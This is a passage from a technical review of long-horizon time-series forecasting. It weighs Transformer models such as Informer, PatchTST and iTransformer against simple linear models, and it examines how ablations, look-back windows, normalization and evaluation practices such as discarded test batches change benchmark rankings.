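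Zeng and colleagues write in the abstract that the linear models beat the Transformers "in all cases", and in the results section that the improvement is 20% to 50% "in most cases". Both claims are defensible for the main comparison, where the improvement is at least 20% in 21 of 36 rows. But in the paper's single-variable forecasts on the four ETT datasets, a Transformer has the lowest MSE in 3 of 16 rows. On ETTm2 at 720 steps, for example, LogTrans has an MSE of 0.160 and the best linear model 0.170.

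### Whether the Transformers could use a longer window

Zeng and colleagues defend the unequal input windows by arguing that each kind of model got the length that suited it. When they trained the models with windows from 24 to 720 steps, the linear models' errors fell substantially on most datasets as the window grew. The Transformers' errors stayed flat or rose, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to overfitting noise in the longer input. If they are right, giving the Transformers 336 steps would not have reduced their errors.

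This is a reasonable defense of comparing each model at its best settings, provided that the Transformers had a fair chance at the longer windows. Zeng and colleagues used the models' default settings throughout, which their designers had chosen for short inputs. A model that overfits a longer window may need a smaller network or stronger regularization. The vision studies repeatedly found that a change that hurts under one training recipe can help under another.

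*Informer* also contains evidence against the general claim. Zhou and colleagues reported that longer inputs lowered the error at long horizons on one variable of ETTh1. For 336-step forecasts, the MSE fell from 0.249 with 336 input steps to 0.186 with 1,200, although not with every increase in input length. For 720-step forecasts, it fell from 0.271 with 720 input steps to 0.257 with 2,880. Zeng and colleagues cite *Informer* as making the same observation as theirs, which is true at most for its short horizons.

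The two experiments may conflict because each token carried one number in the single-variable test but between 7 and 862 in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The window test therefore shows that these networks, which turn each time step into one token, did not benefit from more history when forecasting many variables with default settings. Later Transformers that group time steps into patches did benefit from it.

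### Shuffling the input

Zeng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that self-attention by itself ignores order. Position codes can in principle restore the order information, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a trained model uses it.

Zeng and colleagues shuffled the input window before the models read it, either randomly or by swapping its first and second halves. The table gives the average rise in MSE over four horizons:

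| | Linear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, random order | 81% | 73% | 57% | about 0 |
| ETTh1, halves swapped | 5% | 3% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| Exchange, random order | 27% | about 0 | about 0 | 2% |
| Exchange, halves swapped | 47% | about 0 | 1% | about 0 |

(The paper prints the 2% for Informer under ETTh1, but the individual errors show that its averages for the two datasets changed places.)

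Exchange rates have no daily cycle, and the most recent value is the best guide to the next. Swapping the halves of the input window moves that value to the middle, which hurts Linear more than random shuffling does. ETTh1 is hourly data with a daily cycle. Swapping its two 48-hour halves keeps every value at the same hour of the day, so it does Linear little damage, while random shuffling destroys the cycle.

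The ETTh1 tests affect FEDformer and Autoformer much as they affect Linear. Both models evidently use the order of the series there, so the broad claim that forecasting Transformers lose it does not hold for these two. However, neither uses ordinary attention, and both have components built to find cycles. On Exchange, shuffling affects neither model. One possible reason is that Autoformer fills the future part of its trend with the average of the input window, as *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* describes, and an average does not depend on order. FEDformer builds on the same decomposition. Shuffling would not change a forecast that stays near the average of the last 96 days, and such a forecast would also lose to Repeat, as both models do.

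Informer is the only one of the three whose attention resembles the original kind, and shuffling the input barely changes its errors on ETTh1. But those errors range from 0.974 at 96 steps to 2.720 at 720, more than twice the 1.181 in the main comparison. Always forecasting the long-run average would give an error of roughly 1. A model that does worse than that has learned little from its input in any order, so the small effect of shuffling is weak evidence about what attention can learn.

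The same experiment contains another comparison with equal windows. Zeng and colleagues do not give the window length for it, but Linear's error on ETTh1 at 720 steps is 0.520, close to the 0.515 of a run with 96 steps and far from the 0.624 of the run with 336. With the order intact, FEDformer beats Linear on ETTh1 at every horizon:

| MSE on ETTh1 | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
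| Linear | 0.395 | 0.447 | 0.490 | 0.520 |
| FEDformer | 0.376 | 0.419 | 0.447 | 0.468 |

FEDformer's lead grows from 5% to 10% as the horizon lengthens. The errors are averaged over five runs, which makes them more reliable than most numbers in the paper. On Exchange, Linear's error in the same experiment is 50% lower than FEDformer's at 96 steps (0.080 against 0.161) and 28% lower at 720.

### Informer reduced to one layer

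To find out which parts of a Transformer earn their place, Zeng and colleagues dismantled Informer in stages, with a window of 96 steps. They first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, whose weights stay the same for every input. Next they removed the remaining machinery, such as the small networks between the attention layers, and kept only linear layers and the embedding, the stage that turns raw input into tokens. Last, they removed the embedding, which left plain Linear. Averaged over the four horizons, the MSE was:

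| Model | ETTh1 | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| Attention replaced with linear layers | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Only the embedding and linear layers | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| One linear layer | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that attention and other complex modules are unnecessary, at least on these benchmarks. The average error falls at every stage of simplification, but not at every horizon. On Exchange at 96 steps, for example, replacing the attention raised the error from 0.847 to 1.003.

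The last stage produces the largest improvement, about half of the total on both datasets. Replacing attention accounts for 41% on ETTh1 and 13% on Exchange. The embedding merges all the variables at one time step into a single vector of 512 numbers, so the later layers work with the mixture, whereas plain Linear forecasts each variable only from its own past. The last stage therefore changes both the number of layers and whether variables can influence each other, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

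Zeng and colleagues' ablation shows that Informer's attention made its forecasts worse on ETTh1 when everything else stayed the same. It does not show that ordinary attention would do so, because Informer's version computes full attention for only a quarter of the time steps when the window is this short. They also did not retune the network after each change. A fairer test would have let Informer forecast each variable separately and then removed the attention.

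### Position codes and dates

Transformers for forecasting add two kinds of information to each token, a position code and an encoding of the date and time. Zeng and colleagues removed each in turn on the Traffic dataset, which records how busy roads in the San Francisco area are. With L = 96 and T = 720, the MSE was:

| | Both | No position code | No dates | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.649 | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.663 |
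| Autoformer | 0.638 | 0.660 | 0.769 | 1.300 |
| Informer | 0.864 | 1.472 | 1.259 | 1.512 |

Removing position codes raises Informer's error by 70%, and by 44% at the shorter horizon of 96 steps. On this dataset, Informer therefore relied heavily on each value's position in the window, which is evidence against the idea that attention cannot use order. FEDformer hardly relies on either positions or dates, and Autoformer relies mainly on dates.

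A model that is given dates can also forecast without reading the past closely. Roads fill up at eight o'clock on a Monday whatever happened last week, and the model can learn this pattern from the training data. The Informer paper describes the model's output as relying solely on the time stamps of the steps to predict. Linear is not given dates and must find the weekly pattern in its input window, which is one reason a two-week window helps it so much.

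Zeng and colleagues also tested how much the recent past matters. They had FEDformer and Autoformer forecast the same 720 steps from either the 96 steps just before them or the 96 steps before those. With the earlier input, FEDformer's error on Electricity rose from 0.251 to 0.265 and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. On Traffic, the errors changed by 2% or less. Zeng and colleagues infer that the models pick up only the general trend and cycle, which are almost as clear in the earlier window as in the recent one.

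That inference is plausible, but the test was easy. Both datasets are hourly, so moving the window back by 96 steps shifts it by exactly four days and keeps the hours of the day aligned. Four days is also short compared with the 30-day forecast horizon. Zeng and colleagues did not run the linear models on the same task, so it is unclear whether a good forecaster would have lost more accuracy.

### Less training data

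Zeng and colleagues tested whether small training datasets could explain the Transformers' weak forecasting results, since vision Transformers had done poorly with little training data. They cut the Traffic training data from about 12,300 hours to one year (8,760 hours), and the errors of FEDformer and Autoformer fell in 7 of 8 cases. For example, FEDformer's MSE at 96 steps fell from 0.587 to 0.568. They suggest that a complete year may show seasonal patterns more clearly than a longer period that includes a partial year, and they conclude that the amount of data is not what limits these models.

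The experiment supports that only within a narrow range, because the larger training set is just 1.4 times the size of the smaller one. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' image experiments, the Vision Transformer overtook the ResNet only after a tenfold increase in training data. No single benchmark dataset of 2022 was large enough to test whether forecasting Transformers would gain from a comparable increase.

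## Patched and inverted Transformers answer the linear models, 2022 to 2024

Six months after Zeng and colleagues published their critique, the Transformer PatchTST beat DLinear on most of the same benchmarks with the same default window of 336 steps. PatchTST uses ordinary attention but takes a different form of input. Much of its gain came from techniques that linear models already used or could easily adopt. In 2024, a linear model with PatchTST's normalization and exactly computed weights came within about 5% of PatchTST's error on all seven datasets that allow a comparison, and beat it on two.

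### How PatchTST reads a series

Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer make one token from each time step, and a single hourly reading carries little information on its own. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, took over the Vision Transformer's idea of making a token from a patch of the input. PatchTST forecasts each variable in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the look-back window and divide by its standard deviation.
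2. Cut the window into patches of 16 steps, each starting 8 steps after the last. After padding at the end, a window of 336 steps gives 42 patches.
3. Turn each patch into a vector with a linear layer, add a position code, and pass the vectors through a plain Transformer.
4. Join the output vectors, compute all T future values with one linear layer, and restore the original mean and scale.

Nie and colleagues' model passes each variable through the same network separately, a design they call channel-independence. Zeng and colleagues' linear models also do this, whereas the earlier Transformers mix the variables (channel-mixing).

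Patches also reduce the computation attention requires, because 42 tokens need 1,764 comparisons instead of the 112,896 needed for 336 tokens. On the Traffic dataset, they cut training time from 10,040 seconds to 464.

### PatchTST against DLinear

Nie and colleagues copied DLinear's scores from Zeng and colleagues. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons, for the version of PatchTST with 42 patches:

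| Dataset | PatchTST | DLinear | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.230 | 0.246 | 7% |
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.434 | 9% |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.166 | 3% |
| ILI | 1.539 | 2.169 | 29% |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.423 | 1% |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.431 | 23% |
| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 1% |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.267 | 4% |

PatchTST has the lower error in 30 of the 32 individual comparisons, with one tie and one loss, both on ETTh1. A second version, which reads 512 steps as 64 patches, does slightly better on most datasets.

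PatchTST's two largest error reductions depend on the choice of baseline. Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST with DLinear but not with NLinear, which handles the shifts in level in ILI and ETTh2 much better. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, PatchTST's error of 0.379 is 37% below DLinear's 0.605 but only 4% below the 0.394 that Zeng and colleagues had reported for NLinear. On ETTh1 at the same horizon, NLinear has the lower error, at 0.440 compared with PatchTST's 0.449.

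Nie and colleagues treated the older Transformers more generously, rerunning FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six input window lengths from 24 to 720 steps and keeping the best result. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, FEDformer's error fell from the published 0.379 to 0.326 on ETTm1 but rose from 0.217 to 0.238 on Weather. PatchTST's average error was still 20.2% below the best results from earlier Transformers.

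These reruns also help settle whether Zeng and colleagues' short windows had handicapped the Transformers. Even with a free choice of window, all three lost to DLinear in 29 of 32 comparisons. On the three largest datasets, their errors mostly did not fall as the window grew. PatchTST's fell consistently, so a Transformer can use a long history.

### What the patches and the shared network contributed

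Nie and colleagues removed each of the two design choices in turn, with a window of 336 steps. At a horizon of 96, the MSE was:

| | Weather (21 variables) | Electricity (321) | Traffic (862) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and channel-independence | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.367 |
| Channel-independence only | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.397 |
| Patches only | 0.168 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| Neither | 0.177 | 0.205 | out of memory |
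| FEDformer, best window | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.576 |

Dropping the patches from PatchTST raises its error by 5% to 8%. Dropping channel-independence raises it by 11% on Weather, 51% on Electricity and 62% on Traffic, and makes PatchTST less accurate than FEDformer on the last two. Channel-independence, which the linear models had used from the start, is therefore the more important of the two ingredients.

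Window length matters about as much as anything else on Traffic. Without patches, the error when forecasting 96 steps ahead falls from 0.518 with a 96-step window to 0.397 with a 336-step window, only 3% better than DLinear's 0.410. Patches lower it to 0.367. Nie and colleagues also tried a 380-step window but kept only every fourth value, so that the network again had 96 tokens. The error was 0.447, down from 0.518, so a longer history helps even with most of its values removed.

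This ablation does not isolate the effect of normalizing each window or replace attention with something simpler while keeping the patches. *Unlocking the Power of Patch* (2024) tested such a replacement with a patch-based multilayer perceptron (MLP), which does not use attention.

PatchTST can be pretrained to fill in hidden patches, which a single linear layer cannot. Nie and colleagues hid 40% of the patches during pretraining, then trained the model to forecast. On Traffic at 96 steps, pretraining lowered the error from 0.367 to 0.352. Pretraining on Electricity instead raised the Traffic error to 0.388, so the benefit did not carry over from one dataset to the other.

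### One token per variable

PatchTST cannot use one variable to forecast another. *iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restored this ability by making each variable's entire input window a single token, so that attention compares variables instead of time steps.

*Revisiting Attention for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2024) writes the first stage as Z = XW, where W is a table with L rows and D columns that turns each variable's L past values into a vector of D numbers. LTSF-Linear performs almost the same operation, but its output is the forecast rather than an internal vector. Attention adds only the exchange of information between variables. It receives one token per variable, which means 862 tokens on Traffic and 7 on ETTh1, however long the window is.

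*iTransformer* reports lower errors than linear models on datasets with many variables, where exchanging information between variables can help most. But this margin does not show that attention is the best way to exchange that information. *Data Augmentation in Time Series Forecasting through Inverted Framework* (2025) also inverted an MLP and Mamba, a state-space model. The inverted versions of both, like iTransformer, beat the original models on three benchmarks, so part of the gain comes from the layout of the input.

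Attention across variables also has a limitation that linear layers do not share. *Temporal Operator Attention* (2026) traces it to softmax, which never produces negative weights. If the useful signal is the difference between two sensors, h₁ − h₂, a linear layer can give them weights of 1 and −1, but one set of attention weights can produce only weighted averages of the two. The paper adds a table of weights that may be negative. A full Transformer is less limited, because a second set of attention weights can select the other sensor and a later layer can subtract the result.

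### Hugging Face's defense of the older Transformers

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source machine-learning software, answered Zeng and colleagues without a new architecture. Hugging Face (2023), in *Yes, Transformers are Effective for Time Series Forecasting*, compared Autoformer with DLinear on three of the disputed datasets. The measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's average error by that of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values. Lower is better:

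| MASE | Autoformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Exchange | 1.087 | 1.690 |
| Electricity | 0.751 | 0.831 |

On Traffic, the company tested more models. A plain Transformer did best at 0.876, 9% below DLinear's score, and Informer scored 0.924. All of these forecast each series separately with one shared network. Versions that forecast all 862 series jointly did worse than DLinear, with the plain Transformer scoring 1.046 and Informer 1.131. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding about channel-independence and suggests that channel-mixing had hurt the older Transformers more than attention had.

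The Traffic test measured something different from Zeng and colleagues' experiments. It used a 48-hour window, forecast 24 hours ahead instead of 96 to 720, and covered seven days. The Transformers had only two encoder and two decoder layers with vectors of 16 numbers, and DLinear had 4,700 weights.

The Transformers also received the date and time of each step and selected values from before the 48-hour window, while DLinear received neither. Hugging Face itself attributes DLinear's errors to the missing dates and the short window, which kept it from distinguishing weekdays from weekends. The comparison therefore supports Transformers where history is short and dates are available, but it provides little evidence on whether attention is better than a linear layer when both have the same information.

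### Attention and simple linear rules

A Transformer may lose to a linear model because it cannot express the right forecast or because training fails to find it. In *SAMformer*, Ilbert and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations on a toy problem whose answers follow a linear rule. A Transformer did not recover the rule until they trained it with sharpness-aware minimization, which had also raised the accuracy of Vision Transformers trained without heavy augmentation. Poor results under ordinary training were therefore partly an optimization problem, as in vision, though the toy problem cannot show how much of the gap on real data has the same cause.

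*Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) questioned the need for self-attention, which relates past steps to each other. Its model, CATS, removes self-attention and keeps cross-attention, which selects the relevant parts of the past for each future step. A linear layer does something similar with fixed weights, so the possible advantage of CATS is that its selection changes with the input.

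### Normalization in a linear model

PatchTST's normalization works just as well in front of a single linear layer. Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, combined the two in a model called RLinear. Its reversible instance normalization rescales each window as PatchTST does and adds an adjustable shift and scale. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, summarize the finding as showing that a simple linear model outperforms most deep models on standard datasets. Li and colleagues also tried separate weights for each variable, which helped on some datasets, usually those with more variables.

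Toner and Darlow's own results show where normalization matters. They fitted linear models with and without it:

| MSE at 720 steps | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.900 | 0.380 |
| ETTm2 | 0.415 | 0.349 |
| Exchange | 1.392 | 0.992 |
| ETTh1 | 0.491 | 0.460 |
| Traffic | 0.450 | 0.448 |
| Weather | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.203 |

On ETTh2, normalization more than halves the linear model's error, bringing it level with PatchTST's 0.379. PatchTST's 23% average lead over DLinear on that dataset therefore came mostly from normalization, which doesn't require a Transformer. On the three largest datasets, normalization has almost no effect.

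### Why the linear variants are nearly the same model

By 2024, researchers had proposed several linear forecasters and credited each one's results to its design. Toner and Darlow proved that the designs barely differ in what they can compute. For DLinear, let M be the table that turns a window x into its moving average and I the table that leaves x unchanged. DLinear applies weights W_t to the trend Mx and weights W_s to the remainder:

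x̂ = W_s(I − M)x + W_t Mx = (W_s − W_s M + W_t M)x = W′x

The result is one table of weights applied to the original window. Conversely, any single table W can be written as a DLinear model, because the moving average cancels out when W_s = W_t = W. Decomposition therefore doubles the number of weights without adding expressive power.

The same reasoning applies to normalization. Let μ be the window's mean, σ its standard deviation and b a constant added for each future step. A linear layer between normalizing the window and restoring its scale computes

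x̂ = μ + σ(W(x − μ)/σ + b) = μ + W(x − μ) + σb

The division by σ cancels everywhere except in the constant. Subtracting μ and adding it back forces the weights for each future step to sum to one, as subtracting the last value does in NLinear. The popular models fall into three groups:

| Models | What they compute | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS | Wx + b | None |
| NLinear | Wx + b | Weights for each future step sum to 1 |
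| RLinear, and DLinear or FITS with normalization | Wx + σb | The same, and the constant scales with σ |

FITS, a 2023 model, works on the frequencies in a time series. It is equivalent to a linear model when the input window is at least about as long as the forecast horizon and the model does not filter out high frequencies.

All three groups amount to ordinary linear regression on slightly altered inputs. In the last group, for example, the regression predicts the future values minus μ from the past values minus μ, with σ as one extra input.

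### Computing the weights exactly

Linear regression with a squared-error loss has a closed-form solution, so standard linear algebra gives the best weights for the training data directly. The published models instead used gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps. Because the loss has a single lowest point, different designs in the same group should reach nearly the same weights. Toner and Darlow trained four of them for 50 epochs on ETTh1, with a window of 720 steps and a horizon of 336, and their weights were nearly identical to each other and to the exact solution.

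Across eight datasets and four horizons, the closed-form solution had lower error in 23 of 32 settings (72%). When both models used normalization, it beat DLinear at every horizon on every dataset except Exchange. The simple baseline used in many Transformer papers had therefore been under-optimized too.

The gains were small, though. Where the better of the two closed-form versions beat the best of the seven trained ones, its error was at most 1% lower, and in several settings they tied to three decimals. The closed-form solution lost on Exchange at every horizon. At 720 steps, its error was 0.992 with normalization, against 0.717 for plain Linear trained by gradient descent, whose scores varied widely from run to run. The closed-form solution fits the training data as closely as possible, which can hurt when the test period looks different.

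FITS beat the exact solution on ETTh1 at 720 steps, with an error of 0.428 against 0.460. Toner and Darlow attribute its advantage on small datasets to a side effect of its design, which makes the constant b change very slowly during training and so limits overfitting.

These results allow a rough comparison with PatchTST. The table shows the average MSE over four horizons for PatchTST with 512 steps and for the closed-form linear model with normalization:

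| | PatchTST | Closed-form linear |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.391 | 0.410 |
| ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.423 |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.162 |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| ETTm1 | 0.353 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Weather | 0.226 | 0.217 |

The scores come from two papers with different set-ups. The linear models probably read 720 steps, the window Toner and Darlow used to compare weights. The Weather row is the least reliable, because their DLinear scores 0.145 there at 96 steps, compared with 0.176 in the earlier papers. Even so, most of PatchTST's lead over DLinear disappears once the linear model has a longer window, normalization and exact weights. PatchTST keeps a lead of about 5% on Traffic, the dataset with the most variables. Toner and Darlow suspect that a linear model may be too simple for the larger datasets, and a Transformer's extra capacity could help there.

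### What a small forecasting Transformer learns

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked inside a PatchTST to find out why linear models remain competitive. Language models appear to store more features than their internal vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Researchers look for it by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's internal values from a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In language models, larger dictionaries keep uncovering additional meaningful features.

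Yıldırım trained single-layer PatchTSTs on eight datasets and built feature dictionaries half, one and four times the size of the layer under study. Yıldırım then replaced the layer's values with each dictionary's reconstruction of them to measure how much forecasting information the dictionary had kept. Forecast error differed by an average of only 0.214% between the smallest and largest dictionaries. Multiplying the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 on the standardized scale. Yıldırım concludes that good scores on these benchmarks do not require superposition, and may not require the complex representations that make Transformers useful for language.

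The dictionary test could show little difference between sizes, because even the smallest dictionary raised the error by less than 1% on most datasets and by at most 3.3%. That pattern fits a model with few features, but it would also appear if the layer contributed little to the forecast. Yıldırım reports a separate check that the layer does matter. The study covers only the small network that follows attention, not the attention weights, and it used one random seed per model.

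The model under study was also weaker than the published PatchTST on some datasets. It matched the three-layer version on Weather and Electricity, but its errors were 5% to 8% higher on Traffic and 16% higher on ETTh2 at 336 steps. Yıldırım attributes the gaps to using the same settings for every dataset. The model's average error is also higher on all eight datasets than that of Toner and Darlow's closed-form linear model with normalization, which probably had a longer window. The study therefore describes a Transformer that had learned no more than a linear regression can. A stronger model might work differently internally on Traffic, where the full PatchTST keeps a lead.

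Yıldırım also cites an ablation of TSMixer, a forecaster built from MLPs, in which mixing information across variables had essentially no benefit on these benchmarks. That result is hard to reconcile with iTransformer's gains on datasets with many variables. Two other 2026 studies applied sparse autoencoders to much larger pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-T5-Large and Chronos-2, and did recover interpretable features.

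## Evaluation settings that change forecasting rankings, 2023 to 2026

Rival forecasting models often differ by only a few percent in average error. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups found that settings outside the architecture can shift errors by more than that and sometimes change which model ranks first. These settings include the test batch size, look-back window, preprocessing and choice of datasets. When all models read the same 720 past steps, linear models with a few hundred weights matched PatchTST on most standard datasets, but PatchTST stayed ahead on Traffic.

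### Discarded test data

To score a model, researchers make a forecast from every possible starting point in the test period and process these forecasts in batches. The code that many papers inherited from Informer left out the last batch if it was incomplete, so the reported error depended on the batch size. Luke Darlow noticed the fault, and the FITS developers published a warning and a fix in their code repository. In their forecasting benchmark *TFB*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) found the same practice in the code of FEDformer and PatchTST and measured its effect.

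Their example is ETTh2, whose test period of 2,880 hours allows 2,545 forecasts at a horizon of 336. Batches of 32 leave 17 forecasts over, and batches of 512 leave 497, almost a fifth of the total. Qiu and colleagues scored three models on ETTh2 with different batch sizes:

| Test batch size | Forecasts discarded at T = 336 | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
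| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

On ETTh2, FEDformer has the lowest error when all the test data is scored, but PatchTST does when the batch size is 64 or more and the incomplete final batch is discarded. The ranking therefore depends on the batch size researchers choose, even if they use the same size for every model. If the scores are for 336-step forecasts, PatchTST's average error on the 497 discarded forecasts was about 0.72, twice its error on the rest. The end of the test period is evidently hard to forecast, and PatchTST gains most from skipping it.

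*XCTFormer* (2026) explains that programmers dropped the last batch because older code often averaged batch errors without weighting them by batch size. A last batch of 17 forecasts would then count as much as a full batch of 32, so each of its forecasts would carry nearly twice the normal weight. Newer code keeps all the data and weights each batch by its size.

According to *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a very small linear model, the fault improved scores substantially on ETTh1 and ETTh2 when batches were large but had little effect on other datasets. The leads on those two datasets in the earlier comparisons are therefore less certain. For example, PatchTST's average lead over DLinear on ETTh1 was only 1%.

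In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) inspected the official code of sixteen forecasting projects. In September 2026, five of them (FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still discarded the last test batch by default. RLinear's code did too, but it was last updated before the warning about this practice. xPatch's developers deliberately kept the setting to match the published scores of other models, and they refer readers to separate results without it. Researchers who copy baseline scores from older papers have the same incentive to keep it.

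### The look-back window

Zeng and colleagues had given their linear models 336 past steps and most of the Transformers 96. Ait Yahia and colleagues collected results that show how much the window alone can matter. They averaged the released test scores of CycleNet-Linear, which learns a repeating cycle for each variable, subtracts it, forecasts the remainder with a linear layer and adds the cycle back. They set these beside published scores for SparseTSF, which forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days:

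| MSE, average of four horizons | L = 96 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleNet-Linear, Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| CycleNet-Linear, Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CycleNet-Linear, ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| SparseTSF, Traffic | 0.635 | 0.429 | 0.405 |
| SparseTSF, Electricity | 0.222 | 0.171 | 0.163 |
| SparseTSF, ETTh1 | 0.428 | 0.404 | 0.394 |

On Traffic, the longest window lowers CycleNet-Linear's error by 0.080, while six rival models that all read 720 steps differ in error by only 0.032. On ETTh1, however, CycleNet-Linear does best with 336 steps rather than the longest window.

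The window also affects how the two models compare on Traffic. CycleNet-Linear's error is 23% lower than SparseTSF's with a 96-step window, and their errors are about equal with 720 steps. This is probably because CycleNet-Linear stores the cycle in its weights and receives each window's position in that cycle, whereas SparseTSF can only pick up a weekly pattern from the window itself. Ait Yahia and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly because the SparseTSF scores predate the correction of the test code, though the fault had little effect on Traffic.

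A fixed lookback window can also bias a broader design choice. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues say the common practice of giving every model 96 steps began with iTransformer. They also cite a method whose designers tried windows of up to 3,600 steps for their own model but kept 96 for every baseline. To test the effect, they tuned the window along with each model's other settings, trying 20 configurations per model, dataset and horizon and selecting by validation error.

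Tuning selected a window of 96 steps for channel-independent models in only 11% of cases, while it selected 96 or 192 steps for channel-mixing models in 55%. A shared window of 96 therefore holds back the channel-independent models more. Abdelmalak and colleagues built channel-independent and channel-mixing versions of PatchTST, TSMixer, TimeMixer and Crossformer and compared them on seven standard datasets. After tuning, the channel-independent version had the lower error in 21 of 28 comparisons. Three of the 28 provide no accuracy comparison because one of the two versions ran out of memory on Traffic, which leaves little evidence about this dataset, the one with the most variables.

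The result also depends on the data. Abdelmalak and colleagues repeated the experiment on six simulated systems, such as a double pendulum, whose equations make the variables influence each other. The channel-mixing versions won 18 of 24 comparisons on these systems, and DLinear had the highest error of any model on five of the six. Its error was 45% to 118% higher than that of Crossformer, a Transformer that applies attention first along time and then across variables.

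Crossformer kept most of its advantage on these systems without channel mixing. Its channel-independent version had the second-best average rank, behind only the original. On the Lorenz system, removing mixing raised Crossformer's error from 0.643 to 0.667, while DLinear's error was 0.934. The simulations show that linear models' success on the standard datasets does not necessarily carry over to data with nonlinear dynamics.

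### Hidden weights for each series

Some models described as sharing one network across all variables also learn a few weights for each variable. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that papers often omit this detail, so readers can find it only in the code. TimeMixer, which combines versions of a series at several resolutions, has such weights in its normalization step, but iTransformer does not.

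Moretti and colleagues removed these weights from TimeMixer and added comparable ones to iTransformer. They gave all models the same inputs, with a window and a horizon of 96 steps:

| MSE | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, as designed | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| Electricity, both with weights per series | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| Electricity, both without | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Weather, as designed | 0.164 | 0.170 |
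| Weather, both with weights per series | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| Weather, both without | 0.178 | 0.170 |

As designed, TimeMixer is slightly ahead of iTransformer on both datasets, but iTransformer leads by 4% to 14% when both models handle per-series weights the same way. The per-series weights account for TimeMixer's lead, which a reader of the first comparison might credit to its use of several resolutions.

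Series-specific weights do not always help. On Traffic, they raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435. A model that uses them also cannot forecast a new series without further training, so it solves an easier problem than a model that shares all its weights across series.

### Preprocessing and normalization

Built-in normalization had explained most of PatchTST's lead over DLinear on ETTh2. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested preprocessing more widely. They ran 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition with four optional steps:

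- a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out the size of the fluctuations;
- seasonal differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the same season one cycle earlier;
- first differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous step;
- scaling to mean zero and standard deviation one.

Each step can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations and about 5.1 million experiments. The measure is MASE, the scaled error that Hugging Face also used. The table gives the average over all series for six of the models:

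| MASE | No preprocessing | Scaling only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.48 |

Forecasting benchmarks usually scale the data. With scaling alone, PatchTST has less than half Informer's error and also beats linear regression. With the best combination of preprocessing steps for each model, PatchTST is behind both. First differencing accounts for most of the change. It gives the simpler models and Informer a way to handle a drifting level, which ARIMA and PatchTST already have in another form.

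Galindo Padilha and colleagues also chose the best combination separately for each series, which nearly reversed the rankings. The MLP, the neural network N-BEATS and Informer moved from the three worst average ranks with scaling only to the three best. ETS, a classical method based on exponential smoothing, fell from first to ninth.

This second result is much weaker evidence about the models because the researchers picked each combination by its error on the values it had to forecast, which nobody could do in practice. Picking this way also favors models whose forecasts vary widely between combinations, which may partly explain the large gains for the MLP and Informer.

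The set-up is also far from long-term forecasting. For the 24,000 quarterly series, the models read 4 past values and predicted 8. The researchers did not tune the models' other settings. The results therefore show that preprocessing can change a ranking, but not which model would lead on Electricity or Traffic with equal preprocessing.

### Choosing the datasets

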